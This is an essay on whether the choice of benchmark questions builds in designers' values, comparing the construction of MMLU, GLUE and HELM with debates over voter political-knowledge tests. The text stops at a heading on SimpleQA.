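# Whether the choice of benchmark questions builds in its designers' idea of a competent AI model

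## How a benchmark is made, and where its designers must choose

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring what a model does with them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and follow their progress. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and journalists quote them. Lawmakers rely on benchmarks too, and *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives the EU's AI Act as an example.

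People usually read a benchmark score as a measure of a model's competence, for example in reasoning or medicine. But a benchmark can include only a small sample of the possible questions, and its designers choose that sample. People disagree about whether these choices build in the designers' own idea of a competent model, and much of the disagreement depends on the details of how designers put a benchmark together.

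Some terms from psychology and education are useful here, since people in those fields have argued about tests for far longer. An *item* is one question or task in a test, together with the rule for scoring the answer. *Item selection* covers every decision about which items to include, from where the designers look for them to how much each one counts. The *construct* is the quality the designers want to measure, such as reasoning, political knowledge or safety. Testers can't observe a construct directly, so they have to infer it from answers.

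*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim people make about the construct. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits such as personality, which no one can check against a known right answer. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to language models and warn that where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". *Predictive validity*, which is narrower and easier to check, is how well a score forecasts something people care about outside the test, such as how a model does at real work. A test can have one without much of the other. For example, a vocabulary quiz may forecast children's marks in history quite well even though it doesn't test their knowledge of history.

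### The making of MMLU

For about four years, the usual benchmark for language models was MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because models had reached human-level scores on two earlier language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. MMLU is a useful example because its designers wrote down many of their choices.

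Designers start by naming the construct they want to measure. In this case, a research team mostly from UC Berkeley wanted to measure the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, when it learns from a vast amount of text. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe the construct more broadly, saying that a high score requires "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability". Knowledge and problem-solving ability are different, since a model could know a great deal of law and still reason badly about a case.

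The team then divided the construct into 57 subjects. The paper's stated reason for the list is that these areas are "important for some people to learn", and it adds that 57 is also the number of Atari games in an older benchmark for game-playing programs. Fourteen of the subjects are high-school courses. United States history and European history are separate subjects, while the rest of the world shares a third. The list includes machine learning but no manual trades. None of these choices is sinister, but a team of tradespeople in Nigeria would have chosen different subjects.

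Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free sources online: practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, questions for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The students chose which questions to copy, but examiners had already decided what to ask, for the different purpose of sorting human candidates. The supply of free questions also shaped the benchmark. The team put subjects without thousands of freely available questions into a catch-all group called "Other", along with those that fitted nowhere else.

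Questions borrowed from an existing test still reflect the purpose they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from its problems shows little about how well a model handles large numbers, where language models struggle. MMLU's reliance on American exams raises a similar worry about culture, and other researchers have since checked how many of its questions depend on cultural knowledge.

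After collecting items, designers filter them. They may drop duplicates, unclear questions, or questions they consider too easy. The MMLU team used only text, which ruled out exam questions that depend on a picture, and made sure that every subject had at least 100 questions in the final test. Designers of some later benchmarks went much further with adversarial filtering, keeping only the items that certain existing models answer wrongly.

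Someone must also decide which answers are correct. Researchers often call these answers the "ground truth", and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes them as labels that separate true from false responses, or desired from undesired ones. The answer key for an algebra question records a fact, but in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject the right answer is whatever matches widespread moral intuitions about an everyday situation, so the key records somebody's finding about what most people think. Even factual keys are sometimes wrong. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error.

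Hendrycks and colleagues said they made MMLU multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to grade and had no standard metric. A model reads the question, sometimes after up to five worked examples, and assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D. The letter with the highest probability counts as its answer. The model gets no partial credit and no credit for admitting ignorance. Separately from the score, the researchers compared the confidence of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, with its accuracy. Its average confidence in a subject could be 24 percentage points away from its accuracy.

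The designers then weight the questions and average the scores. In MMLU every question counts the same, so subjects with more questions count for more. The test set has 14,079 questions, an average of about 247 per subject. A subject with the minimum of 100 makes up 0.7% of the total, compared with 1.8% if all subjects counted equally. The weighting hardly changed GPT-3's score, at least at the level of broad disciplines. Its published average was 43.9%, and it would have been 44.2% if the four groups of subjects (humanities, social science, STEM and "Other") had counted equally.

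Finally, designers combine the results into the single number that people remember. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, where guessing would give 25%. How impressive the overall score looked depended on the human comparison. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, so by that standard GPT-3 was already ahead of people. The comparison most people remember is an expert level of 89.8%, which the team estimated from the scores of the top 5% of exam candidates, with "an educated guess" where no such data existed.

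*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this last step is especially harmful because once evaluators have the average, they routinely discard the record of which model answered which question. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a few bad or off-topic questions are driving the result.

### What replaced it

MMLU stopped being useful once the leading models scored so high that it no longer separated them, a problem researchers call saturation. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the best scores from GPT-3's 43.9% to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 and then to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which is above the estimate for human experts. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error in that gap. A smaller result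 means a more saturated benchmark. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated.

MMLU's successors differ in what their designers thought was wrong with it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares several. MMLU-Pro has harder questions and controls for the order of the answers. LiveBench uses recent material, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Humanity's Last Exam consists of deliberately difficult questions that experts wrote for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year.

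The larger change has been from answering questions to carrying out tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real software faults. Independent testers put the best models at 96–97% by July 2026, so this benchmark too is nearly saturated. Switching tests can change the headline score even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a combined index of several benchmarks, replaced some of the saturated ones with harder tests, and VentureBeat reported that top models then scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version.

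Newer formats also build in choices. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark task usually states the goal, makes the necessary information available and grants permission to act. Office work is seldom like that. They checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work inside organisations, such as divided authority and knowledge spread among colleagues, and only 23% claimed to include any of them. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the benchmarks from the papers' text, so the exact share deserves some caution.

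### How designers choose in general

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark designers in general handle the decisions that MMLU's designers faced. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They divided the papers among 29 expert reviewers, who filled in the same questionnaire for each. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between the study's percentages mean little.

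The reviewers found a definition of the construct in 78.2% of the papers. They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that researchers use the term in several ways or have no clear definition of it, as with "harmlessness". These figures imply that only about four benchmarks in ten rest on a stated definition that most researchers would accept. For the rest, the items themselves largely determine what the construct is.

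How designers sample items affects whose judgement the test reflects. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, they relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever dataset was readily available, and in another 27.0% they relied on it partly. More than half (55.2%) made at least some use of targeted sampling, in which designers define a space of possible tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Just 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space. Only random sampling prevents designers from choosing the individual items, although they still decide which tasks the space includes.

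Designers also reused material from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases and drew on human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%, with some doing both. Such reuse can carry one team's choices into later benchmarks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a set answer, which favours constructs that can be tested with short, settled answers. Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

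The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released on their own. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) is broader and more recent but gives less detail on each benchmark. Wang mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark between January 2022 and August 2026, and he treats each benchmark as a record of what its designers expected a model to do. From January–August 2024 to the same months of 2026, the share of papers testing agents, systems that take actions with tools or in a software environment, rose from 9.0% to 28.3%. The share using a language model to score answers rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, while the share in which people scored answers directly fell from 9.8% to 4.7%.

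A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, read and labelled the papers for Wang. He checked by hand whether a sample of 100 belonged in the collection, and 99 did, but he did not audit the labels that produce these percentages. Both increases would remain even if 5% of each year's labels were wrong in the least favourable direction, so the trend is probably real, though the exact percentages may be wrong. The growth of machine scoring shifts some of the judgement about what counts as good from the designers to the models that grade the answers. Wang worries that these models may share blind spots with the models being tested.

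Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, traced the benchmarks in a public registry to their makers' institutions and found that the United States, China and the United Kingdom accounted for 83% of them. They also measured influence, by combining citations with the number of programmers who had bookmarked the benchmark's code, and credited nearly half of it to three institutions. These figures may be inaccurate because a language model supplied each researcher's affiliation and the registry favours well-documented projects in English. Even with a generous allowance for error, benchmark designers are a small and concentrated group.

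Designers make choices at every step, from naming the ability to be tested to averaging the final scores. It is less clear whether those choices reflect a view of competence. The students who gathered questions for MMLU may have had no theory of what makes a model competent and simply taken questions that were free, in which case any view of competence belongs to the examiners who wrote them. Even an obvious slant in the questions might not change how models rank. If the models that do best on one set of questions also do best on almost any other, a team with different tastes would have ranked them in much the same order.

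## The view that tests reflect their designers' worldview: the case from voter-knowledge tests

Fifteen years before MMLU appeared, political scientists were arguing over what a short list of factual questions can reveal about voters' competence. Some researchers thought the scores showed that many citizens know too little to vote well. Others replied that the tests mostly reflected what political scientists like to know.

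### The standard test

A political knowledge test is a short set of factual survey questions that researchers use to judge how informed voters are. The best-known set comes from Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993), in *Measuring Political Knowledge*. They recommended five questions about American national politics, choosing them on the evidence of surveys from 1990 and 1991:

| What the respondent had to know | Correct answers |
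|---|---|
| What office Dan Quayle held (vice president) | 84% |
| Who decides whether a law is constitutional (the Supreme Court) | 68% |
| Which party is more conservative | 57% |
| Which party had the most members in the House of Representatives | 55% |
| What majority Congress needs to override a president's veto (two-thirds) | 37% |

On these figures the average respondent would have got three of the five right, which is hardly total ignorance. Other questions went much worse. In the same surveys only 5% could say what job William Rehnquist held, and he was Chief Justice, the head of the Supreme Court. (Later experiments, which Boudreau and Lupia (2011), in *Political Knowledge*, review, suggest that the way interviewers asked such questions and coders marked the answers made the public look more ignorant than it was.)

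Many people have concluded from results like these that the public is ignorant about politics and therefore makes incompetent decisions. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), who defends the tests in *Political Knowledge*, gives two reasons to worry about political ignorance. Uninformed votes may do harm when enough people cast them. And since people who are white, educated, older and male tend to score higher, and high scorers are more likely to vote, ignorance may help to keep everyone else at a disadvantage.

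Delli Carpini and Keeter were open about drawing their questions from textbooks, writers about citizenship, decades of opinion polls and their own experience of teaching introductory courses. They also surveyed a random sample of American political scientists about what an average citizen should know, and 111 replied. The institutions and processes of government was the only one of eight topics that a majority (65%) called essential. The later trial survey included eight of the ten specific facts these political scientists endorsed most often. The two researchers wrote that choosing a test's content "ultimately depends upon values" and that no mathematical method can settle it.

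They then used statistics to narrow the list. In 1989 they asked 610 people 42 questions by telephone and dropped three questions that performed badly. For each remaining question, they calculated how strongly a correct answer correlated with the person's total on the other questions. They repeated this with the 1990–91 surveys to choose the final five.

This filter takes its standard from the original pool of questions, even though it looks neutral. A question does well when the people who get it right also get the other questions right. In the 1989 survey, naming one's own governor or member of Congress did worse than average by this measure, and neither question is among the five. Yet someone voting in a congressional race arguably has more use for the name of the sitting member than for the size of a veto-proof majority. Delli Carpini and Keeter attributed the weak result of a similar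 question, naming a House candidate, to some races being far more prominent than others. That is a good reason to drop the question from a national scale, but it has little to do with whether voters need to know the answer.

### Lupia's objection

Arthur Lupia, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that much of this research had gone wrong at the start. *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* (Lupia, 2006) describes an "elitist move", in which a writer takes "a self-serving worldview as the basis for evaluating voters". He saw it both in the widely cited knowledge tests and in common claims about what voters ought to know. In his view, most of the test questions come from the shared outlook of a small circle of academics, journalists and political professionals, who assume that the answers are as valuable to citizens with quite different responsibilities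 as to themselves.

Lupia also complained that most of the questions lack a "replicable or transparent logic" connecting the answers to the quality of voters' decisions. That is a little harsh on Delli Carpini and Keeter, who published their procedure in enough detail for anyone to repeat their poll of political scientists and their statistics. But the procedure didn't include checking whether people who knew the answers voted any better.

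The complaint about elitism contains two claims, one about who wrote the questions and one about whether the answers matter. The first is weak on its own, because a fact that interests professors may still be useful to a voter, and a panel of bus drivers could also write irrelevant questions. The second claim is stronger, and Lupia had developed it a year earlier.

Lupia's *Necessary Conditions for Improving Civic Competence* (2005) starts from the dictionary sense of competence, which is having enough ability to accomplish something. It defines civic competence as a citizen's ability to accomplish well-defined tasks as a voter, juror or legislator. Each task must be one that a person either accomplishes or doesn't. If someone who knows facts X, Y and Z can accomplish task T, it makes sense to call that person competent at T. Nobody can be called competent in this sense until someone has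 specified T.

Lupia then looks at how critics of voters usually argue. They observe that person A does not know X, and conclude that A will vote incompetently in election T. For the conclusion to follow, X must be necessary for voting competently in T. The critic therefore has to show that nobody could do so without X, whether by using only some of the facts on the critic's list or by using different facts. A single person who votes competently without knowing X would refute the claim. Lupia says that many critics never attempt or complete the proof.

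Suppose the task in a local school board election is to vote for the candidate whose plans for the schools come closest to what the voter wants. One voter has a daughter at a school that the board may close. She knows which candidates would keep it open but not who the Chief Justice is. Her neighbour reads Supreme Court opinions but has never heard of any of the candidates. A researcher who judged them by whether they could name the Chief Justice would wrongly rate the neighbour as the more competent voter in this election.

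Lupia thinks the Chief Justice's name is necessary for very few, if any, of the tasks society asks of most citizens. In several state and local surveys, Delli Carpini and Keeter had found that knowledge of state and local government was structurally distinct from knowledge of national politics, and they warned that the best measure of one might not be the best measure of the other. Their finding supports Lupia's view, at least for local elections.

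The Chief Justice's name is an easy example for Lupia, and it isn't among the five recommended questions. Some of those five come closer to passing his test. A voter who wants to choose the more conservative of two candidates, and knows only their parties, needs to know which party is more conservative or some other fact that would tell her the same thing. In the 1990–91 surveys, 43% of respondents failed to correctly answer the question about which party is more conservative. So even by Lupia's method, a low score can mean that some voters lack knowledge they need for some tasks.

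He also argues that no one, including the people who wrote the test, can know "all the facts" before voting, though people sometimes say citizens should. A voter choosing a member of Congress, for example, cannot know what crises will come up during the term or what compromises the member will have to make.

Lupia suspects that the usual lists of facts often reflect the jobs of the people who draw them up. Auto mechanics and political pundits need different knowledge for their work, he says, and it would be silly for a mechanic to insist that a pundit know how to fix a car. It may be just as silly for people who are paid to know about politics to expect the same knowledge of someone who votes occasionally. The comparison is only partly apt, because voters take part in the elections that pundits talk about, so the facts the two groups need should overlap more than the example suggests. Lupia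 allows that the facts professionals value may be necessary, but he says some professionals have never asked whether they are.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2006), described Lupia's papers from this period as a contrarian defence of the average voter's competence. The necessity argument is narrower. It counters one argument for the conclusion that voters are incompetent. Lupia calls that conclusion "premature, at best", but it might still be true, because a voter who doesn't know X may also be ignorant of every other fact that would have been enough for a competent choice. Boudreau and Lupia accept that citizens don't know many things about politics, and they present experiments on when people can choose competently without the usual facts.

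### Changing the questions

Lupia argues from logic, which leaves open how much the choice of questions affects who looks informed. A survey can test this. If the same people scored highest whatever the topic, the designers' tastes would matter less.

Researchers tried this in the 2015 wave of the Youth and Participatory Politics survey, a national sample of 2,772 Americans aged 15 to 29 with extra Black and Latino respondents. They asked the five standard questions almost unchanged, with Joe Biden in place of Dan Quayle. They also asked respondents to match six names to six short descriptions. The researchers classed the six people as victims of violence or unfair prosecution by the state. They included Eric Garner, who died after a police officer choked him in New York, and Michael Brown, whom an officer shot in Ferguson, Missouri.

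| Average number correct | White | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five traditional questions | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Six questions about victims of state violence | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

White respondents did best on the first set and Black respondents on the second. Both results held when the researchers adjusted for education, age, sex, region and several other differences between the groups. To check whether the gaps came from questions that worked differently in different groups, they picked out two questions from each set that behaved similarly in all three groups, and found the same pattern. The correlation between the two kinds of knowledge was 0.32, so people who did well on one set were only somewhat more likely to do well on the other.

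The researchers argue that the usual questions cover only the side of government that involves elections and legislatures. Many young people in poor Black and Latino neighbourhoods have more to do with the police and the courts. Anyone who used only the traditional questions would conclude that young Black Americans know less about politics than young white Americans. The researchers think this would be a mistake because the two groups know different things.

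The result is strong evidence that the choice of questions can reverse a comparison between groups, but it doesn't show that the second set is fairer. Researchers with a view of politics chose those questions too, and they expected Black respondents to do best on them. All six people they asked about were Black. One of them, Renisha McBride, was shot dead after she crashed her car and knocked on a stranger's door, which is not an obvious case of state violence. Latino respondents came last on both sets, but the researchers themselves suggest that immigrant communities might know most about immigration authorities, a different part of the same subject. They say that recognising victims is only part of knowing about state violence.

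The new questions also fail Lupia's test. A person could hold well-founded views on policing and know every sheriff candidate's position on it without being able to match Marissa Alexander's name to her case. Knowing the names also didn't always go along with being more active in politics. Black respondents who knew more were less likely to have joined a protest and more likely to think that government leaders cared little about people like them, while white respondents who knew more were more likely to vote. A different team of designers would have ranked these groups differently, but the survey can't be used to determine which team's questions measure competence better.

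Six names are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014), in *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge*, used 335 questions from 31 national surveys carried out between 2007 and 2010. They classified a question as "surveillance" if the fact it asked about had become true in the 100 days before the survey, and "static" if the fact was older. They also separated questions about particular policies from general ones about institutions and politicians.

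The combinations give four kinds of question. A static, general question would be what the filibuster is, and a recent, general one would be which post Barack Obama had just nominated Hillary Clinton for. A static policy question is whether children born in the United States to illegal immigrants are automatically citizens, and a recent policy question is whether President Bush's new plan for Iraq meant more troops.

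Education has long been the strongest predictor of political knowledge, but Barabas and colleagues found that its importance depends heavily on what researchers ask. On static general questions, a college graduate was 27 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than an otherwise typical person with only a high-school diploma. The difference was 7 points on recent policy questions, because schools can teach how Congress works but not last month's legislation. Standard tests lean towards static general facts, where education makes the most difference. A test with more recent policy questions would show a smaller gap between graduates and everyone else, though graduates would probably still be ahead.

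The gap between men and women varied too. On questions with no special relevance to women, men led by 6 to 13 points, depending on the kind of fact. Their lead was generally smaller on questions that concerned women, such as how many women sit on the Supreme Court. Women led by 7 points on those about older policy facts, but that comparison rests on just two questions and could be chance. Delli Carpini and Keeter had noticed the same tendency in 1989, when women trailed men by less on issues like abortion and women's suffrage than in general.

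The comparisons so far are between groups of citizens, but the claim that voters are incompetent usually concerns the public as a whole, where question choice is a more basic problem. Burnett (2016), in *Reconsidering the Construct Validity of "Political Knowledge"*, compared what people knew about politics with what they knew about other subjects. He found that the comparison was very sensitive to which questions he used, so a single researcher's selection could change the conclusion about voters. Hard questions about politics and easy ones about sport will make people seem to follow sport and neglect politics, and it is hard to tell whether a question about the Senate is as difficult as one about baseball. Burnett also corrected one of his own questions in a footnote, because it asked about a first nomination for vice president without specifying a major party.

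However, Burnett and McCubbins (2018) found in *Is political knowledge unique?* that political knowledge lies largely on the same dimension as knowledge of shopping, sport, geography and the rules of the road, so people who know a lot about one tend to know a lot about the others. The two findings are compatible because a test may rank individuals in roughly the right order without showing whether the people in the middle know enough.

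### Whether the facts have to be necessary

Ahlstrom-Vij accepts Lupia's logic but denies that it applies to the tests. If the aim were to teach people to vote competently, he says, it would be important to find the facts they need. But a test is meant to find out what people already know, so its questions only have to be diagnostic. He compares this to medicine, where a sign can reveal an illness without being necessary or sufficient for it. A British voter can be competent without knowing that the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation. Still, people who follow politics will probably know it and people who don't probably won't, so a researcher can use the answer as evidence of what else they know.

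This is a good reply to the complaint about trivia, and it explains why a researcher might keep the Chief Justice question without believing that anyone needs the answer. Delli Carpini and Keeter had some direct evidence for it. They gave 21 people a four-question knowledge test, had them discuss political issues in small groups for about two hours, and counted how often each person used facts. Test scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the use of facts, and predicted it better than education, income or interest in politics did. The study was small, and using facts in a discussion is not the same as voting well, but scores on the four questions were related to how people talk about politics outside a test.

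However, a question can be diagnostic for one group and much less so for another. Someone who follows news about the police closely but ignores Congress will do badly on the standard five questions. Ahlstrom-Vij's evidence for the tests does not rule out this problem. He argues that political knowledge is a resource, so privileged people should score higher on a good test, and they do score higher on the standard tests. But they would also score higher on a test slanted towards what they happen to know.

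A diagnostic question can suggest that one person knows more than another, but to call either of them incompetent, a researcher has to say how much knowledge is enough. Ahlstrom-Vij bases this threshold on Lupia's own definition of competence. Lupia had written that a voter is competent if she reaches the conclusion she would have reached with the best available information, however she gets there. On this view, she may rely on a cue such as her party's endorsement instead of the details. By Ahlstrom-Vij's test, people know enough if knowing more would not change their political choices.

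Researchers can't observe how a voter would have chosen with more knowledge, so they estimate it. They take a large survey that includes a knowledge test and measure how political choices vary with test scores among people who are alike in traits such as age, sex, income and education. Then they use that pattern to predict how everyone would have chosen with a perfect score. They call any difference between the prediction and what people actually said an information effect.

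Ahlstrom-Vij lists several estimates of how much results would change if voters were better informed. Larry Bartels estimated that incumbents in American presidential elections do almost five percentage points better than they would if every voter were fully informed. Scott Althaus found an average shift of 6.5 points across a range of survey questions. Ahlstrom-Vij's own estimate for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using answers to four true-or-false questions, is 4.3 points. These figures count against the idea that voters do just as well without the facts. But they depend on the assumption that a low scorer who learned more would come to think like a high scorer of the same age and income. People who follow politics may differ from those who don't in ways that the surveys did not record.

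Estimates of information effects also depend on the questions, because "fully informed" here means a perfect score on a particular test. In a survey from February 2007, Barabas and colleagues found no clear relationship between scores on a scale of 25 knowledge questions and approval of President Bush. When they separated the questions by type, people who knew more of the static general facts approved of him less, and people who knew more of the recent general facts approved of him more. An estimate of what a fully informed public would have thought of Bush could therefore have been more or less favorable depending on the questions used. They could run this kind of analysis on only a few of their surveys, so it is no more than a warning about information effects.

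Lupia's remedy is to state the task first and then ask which facts would help with it. This is sound advice, but it leaves many choices to whoever states the task. In one of Lupia's examples, a competent vote is the one a person would cast if she knew where the candidates stood on a list of major policy debates. Whoever writes that list has to decide whether to include policing. Someone who thinks elections exist to remove bad governments would set a different task, such as working out which officials were to blame for a recession. Lupia deliberately leaves these choices open because he treats competence as a technical skill and takes no side on which values should guide politics. But once a researcher has written the task down, other people can at least see the choice and object to it.

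## The same view applied to AI benchmarks

Critics of AI benchmarks have reached conclusions much like Lupia's. They argue that choosing questions for a model requires deciding which abilities are worth having, and that this decision depends on what the designers value. The most developed version of the argument compares benchmarks with IQ tests and builds on an earlier paper about why designers have to choose.

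### Why no test can cover everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After seeing rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think that adding tasks cannot make a benchmark measure a general ability such as understanding language, just as adding rooms could not make the museum complete.

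One of their examples is GLUE, a predecessor of MMLU whose makers presented it as a test of general language understanding. They informally asked colleagues for ideas, collected 30 proposals, and cut these to eight or nine tasks, mostly for practical reasons such as licensing and whether existing models still had room to improve. The remaining tasks don't cover what speakers mean beyond what they literally say, or test negation properly.

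Another example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Other researchers traced where the pictures came from and found that 45% were from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A separate team found that Hindi searches would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, and even of spices.

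Leaving things out is not a serious flaw in a test. Pollsters can learn a good deal about a whole country from a thousand interviews because they can draw names at random from something like a list of the population. Nobody has a list of everything people do with language, so GLUE's designers had to rely on their own judgement and that of their colleagues. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful. They want designers to test models on concrete, well-defined tasks, which is close to Lupia's advice, and to investigate broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing a model's errors.

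### Intelligence as a thick concept

GLUE's tasks could be arbitrary without expressing anyone's values. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that values come in anyway because intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. If I call someone open-minded, I describe how she tends to behave and also praise her, whereas if I call her left-handed, I only describe her.

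Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that intelligence is a thick concept when people treat it as a matter of degree. Calling one model more intelligent than another describes what each can do and also ranks one above the other. The description and the ranking are hard to separate because people decide whether an ability is part of intelligence partly by whether they think it is worth admiring. IQ tests often measure how well people can repeat a string of digits from memory but rarely whether they can notice that a friend is upset, which many people would consider the more valuable skill.

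Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem with statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a hidden general factor, *g*, to explain why. Some researchers would define what they study as *g*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers also study families of abilities, such as working memory, and they disagree about how many there are and what to call them. Researchers have also long worried that *g* may vary with the tasks in the test.

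*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to artificial general intelligence, a label for AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. It contends that every definition of the term depends on what some group considers valuable.

I think the argument works best for broad labels such as intelligence, reasoning and safety. "Multiplies six-digit numbers correctly" is a plain description, and people with opposite values could agree on a model's score. Their values would affect only whether they chose to run the test and how much weight they gave it in a broader score.

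Some evidence suggests that the broad labels are a problem in practice. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that shared a safety label often agreed only weakly on the ranking, as one would expect if their designers meant different things by the same word. Two benchmarks with different capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as well as two with the same label. The choice of label may therefore matter a lot for safety and much less for capability.

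### From SuperGLUE to HELM

Values enter a benchmark most obviously through the choice of tasks, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li illustrate with two tests. SuperGLUE, which followed GLUE, has eight language tasks. Its makers averaged the results into one number, which they offered as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) took a different approach with their benchmark, HELM. They begin *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* by stating that benchmarks "orient AI" and "encode values and priorities". They first mapped the situations in which people might use a language model and the qualities people might want from it. Then they chose from this map and published a list of what they had left out, including every language except English.

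HELM had 16 core scenarios, such as summarising news and detecting toxic comments. For each one, the team tried to measure seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric.

The extra measures sometimes revealed things that an average would hide. Meta's OPT model did best on a collection of tweets, but it was much worse at predicting tweets in African American English than in white English. HELM's designers cared about more than SuperGLUE's did, but across the scenarios as a whole, a model's accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated.

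Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise HELM for openly treating its choice of tasks as a choice of values. Stating the choice openly makes it easier to dispute, as with Lupia's stated tasks. They also point out that using a single overall ranking is a choice, since it simplifies decisions but hides trade-offs.

Later HELM projects have made that choice too. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produced with a company called Arabic.AI, reports a mean score over seven existing benchmarks. Arabic.AI's model had the highest mean and came first on six of the seven. I see no evidence that the partnership affected the result, and CRFM publishes every question and response for others to check. But the organisers excluded models that always reason at length before answering, and a different rule would have let in more competitors. Liang and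 colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that kept changing with the technology, but it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the documentation for CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Which kind of validity counts

To show that a benchmark works, its designers must decide what counts as working. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict school results, jobs and health. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that people find these predictions impressive because they care about education, work and health. People who cared mainly about kindness would want a test that predicted it.

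AI researchers face the same choice. They can check a benchmark against other tests of the same ability or against how well models do real work, but if they use real work, they have to decide whose. Someone who builds a test for toxic language must decide whether it should match the judgement of annotators in one country or in several.

Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but you might want 99% or more for a mushroom you intend to eat. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. People should demand stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, and deciding how much harm is too much is partly an ethical question.

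### How a benchmark can entrench one kind of model

The last way values can enter, according to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, is through path dependence, in which early choices make the alternatives harder to adopt later. To use IQ testing as the example again, suppose a school uses test scores to decide which pupils get the best teaching. Pupils with low scores then learn less and do badly on the next test, which seems to confirm that the first one was right.

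Something similar could happen with types of AI model. Researchers put their effort into whatever does well on the popular benchmarks, and software and hardware companies then cater to it. Other approaches fall further behind and look even worse on the next benchmark. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involved matching sequences of words, which suits the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much GLUE's choice of tasks helped transformers become dominant. They also note that computer vision models rely more on texture and less on shape than people do when recognising objects, and the usual benchmarks don't penalise them for it.

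It is hard to know how strong this effect has been, because nobody can rerun the past decade with different benchmarks. Transformers have since done well at many tasks very different from GLUE's, including the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, so their GLUE scores can't have reflected only a quirk. But another approach might have done better with the same money and attention. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't claim to know whether one would have, but they give Bayesian models as an example of an approach that never got that support.

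Once designers have settled the tasks and the standard of evidence, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want them to judge the results only by what helps to find the truth, so they don't conclude that scores are a matter of opinion. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes the bolder claim that benchmarks do not reveal capability directly but "construct it through particular task definitions". I think this is plausible for a label like common sense but less so for simpler achievements, because whether a model has repaired a program doesn't depend on what the designers call the ability.

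### SimpleQA's rules

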